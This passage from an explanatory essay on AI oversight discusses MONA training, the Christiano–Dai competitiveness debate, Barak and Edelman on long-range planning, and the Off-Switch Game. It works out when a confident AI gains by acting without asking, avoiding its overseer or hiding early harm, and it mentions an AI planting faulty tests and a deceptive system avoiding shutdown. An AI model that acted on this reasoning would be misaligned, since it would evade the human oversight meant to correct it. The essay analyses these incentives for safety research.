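Christiano answered that he meant preferences like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it", as the user would judge after careful reflection, rather than ones as narrow as starting a car company. The system could then pursue resources whose value the user did not yet see. Dai objected that Christiano seemed to rely on narrow preferences when arguing that such a system would be safe, and on much broader ones when arguing that it could compete.

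Dai was writing about Christiano's proposals more than five years before MONA, but the objection also applies to MONA. If the overseer approves only steps that they could have used themselves, the system is relatively safe but may lose to rivals. Relying on a much stronger predictor makes the system more competitive, but the overseer then has to trust the predictor. Anyone defending MONA should assume the same kind of approval when arguing that it is safe as when arguing that it performs well.

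Rivals may gain less than Dai fears. Barak and Edelman argue in their 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, that intelligence brings diminishing returns as plans get longer. Powerful computers beat simple rules at forecasting the weather a few days ahead, but no amount of computing beats the seasonal average far enough into the future. Companies and countries are similarly unpredictable, so an elaborate plan that depends on a long chain of moves and countermoves would soon go wrong.

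Barak and Edelman compare two ways for a company to use AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and could explain how this would improve a figure that people understand. An AI chief executive would follow a strategy that had no short explanation and paid off only if the company stuck to it and trusted it blindly. Barak and Edelman expect most of AI's value to come from advisers and engineers, whose work people can evaluate on its own merits. The adviser's suggestion is a J-curve, and an overseer using MONA could approve it. If they are right, MONA would mainly give up strategies like the chief executive's, which would seldom have worked anyway.

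As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, while doctors scored 1.2 above. If reasoning ability were decisive for long-range decisions, Barak and Edelman would expect the heads of companies to score in the top 0.1 percent.

This is weak evidence. Companies also choose their leaders for experience and for skills that the test did not measure. Heads of larger firms score higher, rising from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest group to 0.6 and then 0.85, which suggests that ability matters in the job. Differences among people may also be a poor guide to an AI system that reasons far better than any of them.

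The argument from unpredictability is stronger, but a planner can do well without predicting the distant future by keeping its options open, gathering resources and changing course as events unfold. A small advantage can also accumulate. A firm that grows 2 percent a year faster than an equally large rival will be about 22 percent bigger after ten years, even if neither can forecast the tenth year.

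Barak and Edelman also expected long-range planning to be hard to train. If each step has a 5 percent chance of leading to a dead end, a system has only a 0.6 percent chance of completing 100 steps and earning a reward to learn from. Despite this obstacle, agents have since learned to finish many tasks that would take a person hours. Training a system to run a company for ten years is harder, because a developer cannot restart the decade and let the system try again. Even the AI-written proof about fluid flow counts as short-term work in their sense, because a proof checker could verify it as soon as it was finished.

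They anticipated MONA in a prediction about an AI programmer that also wrote the tests for its future work. They argued that it would not plant a faulty test to make later tasks easier if training rewarded each task separately. Farquhar and colleagues' programming experiment supports this, and also shows that a system can learn such a trick when training counts a later reward.

Nobody has measured how much an organisation would lose by giving up plans it can't understand. The loss probably varies by field. It would be large in Go. Barak and Edelman's argument is stronger for running a hospital, where staff, patients and governments all respond unpredictably. The loss is also easier to accept when no competitor can exploit it.

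### When a system gains by letting people stop it

MONA influences the plans a system learns. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to study whether a system that already has a plan would let a person stop it. A robot in the model wants whatever is best for a human but, unlike the human, does not know exactly what that is. It is considering an action and is uncertain of the action's value to the human. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

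If the human always decides correctly, the robot can never do better than to ask, because the human will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Asking is strictly better as long as the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. A robot that is certain gains nothing from asking, and if it also thinks the human might decide wrongly, it does better by acting on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should not offer an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool.

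Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the model to any set of beliefs and any rate of human error. As in the earlier decision rule, let p be the chance of a good plan, B the gain and L the loss. The human allows a good action with probability g and a bad one with probability b. The expected values are then

- acting without asking: pB − (1 − p)L
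- asking: pgB − (1 − p)bL
- switching off: 0

The table shows the results when a good plan gains 10 and a bad one loses 30. The fallible overseer makes the wrong decision 20 percent of the time for both good and bad plans.

| Chance that the plan is good | Act without asking | Ask a perfect overseer | Ask a fallible overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | 5 | 1 |
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 5.2 |
| 98% | 9.2 | 9.8 | 7.7 |

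In the first two rows, the system does best by asking the overseer, even though the overseer is fallible. In the last row, the system is so confident that the overseer's mistakes would do more harm than the oversight would prevent, so it would do better to act alone.

The condition can also be written in terms of a likelihood ratio, the overseer's chance of stopping a bad plan divided by its chance of stopping a good one. When acting alone is better than switching off, asking is worthwhile only if this ratio is high enough. If the AI is 80 percent confident that its plan is good, the ratio must exceed 1.3, and at 98 percent it must exceed about 16. The fallible overseer's ratio is 4, so asking is worthwhile only in the first case.

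An overseer who is too easily alarmed by early harm could fail even the easier test. Suppose the overseer stops 90 percent of bad plans but also 80 percent of farsighted ones, because both begin badly. A bad plan is then only about 1.1 times as likely to be stopped as a farsighted one. If the system is 80 percent confident that its plan is good, asking is worth 1 and acting alone is worth 2, so even a system whose only goal was to help would have a reason to avoid the overseer or hide the early harm. Better judgement about J-curves would also make such a system easier to control.

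The system makes this calculation using its own beliefs, which may be wrong. If it is 98 percent confident when only 80 percent of such plans are good, it will act without asking and gain 2 on average, whereas asking would have gained 5.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should make systems suitably uncertain about what people want. Such a system could still have a wrong picture of the world and be overconfident about something else, such as whether the nurses will transfer.

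The model also assumes that the system wants what is best for the human, so it offers no protection against a system that is deceptive or has the wrong aim. Such a system may gain by avoiding the off switch, however good the overseer's judgement is. MONA does not depend on that assumption in the same way, because its training does not count later rewards. Those rewards therefore give a system no incentive to prevent a future shutdown, unless its overseers would approve of the steps that prevented it.
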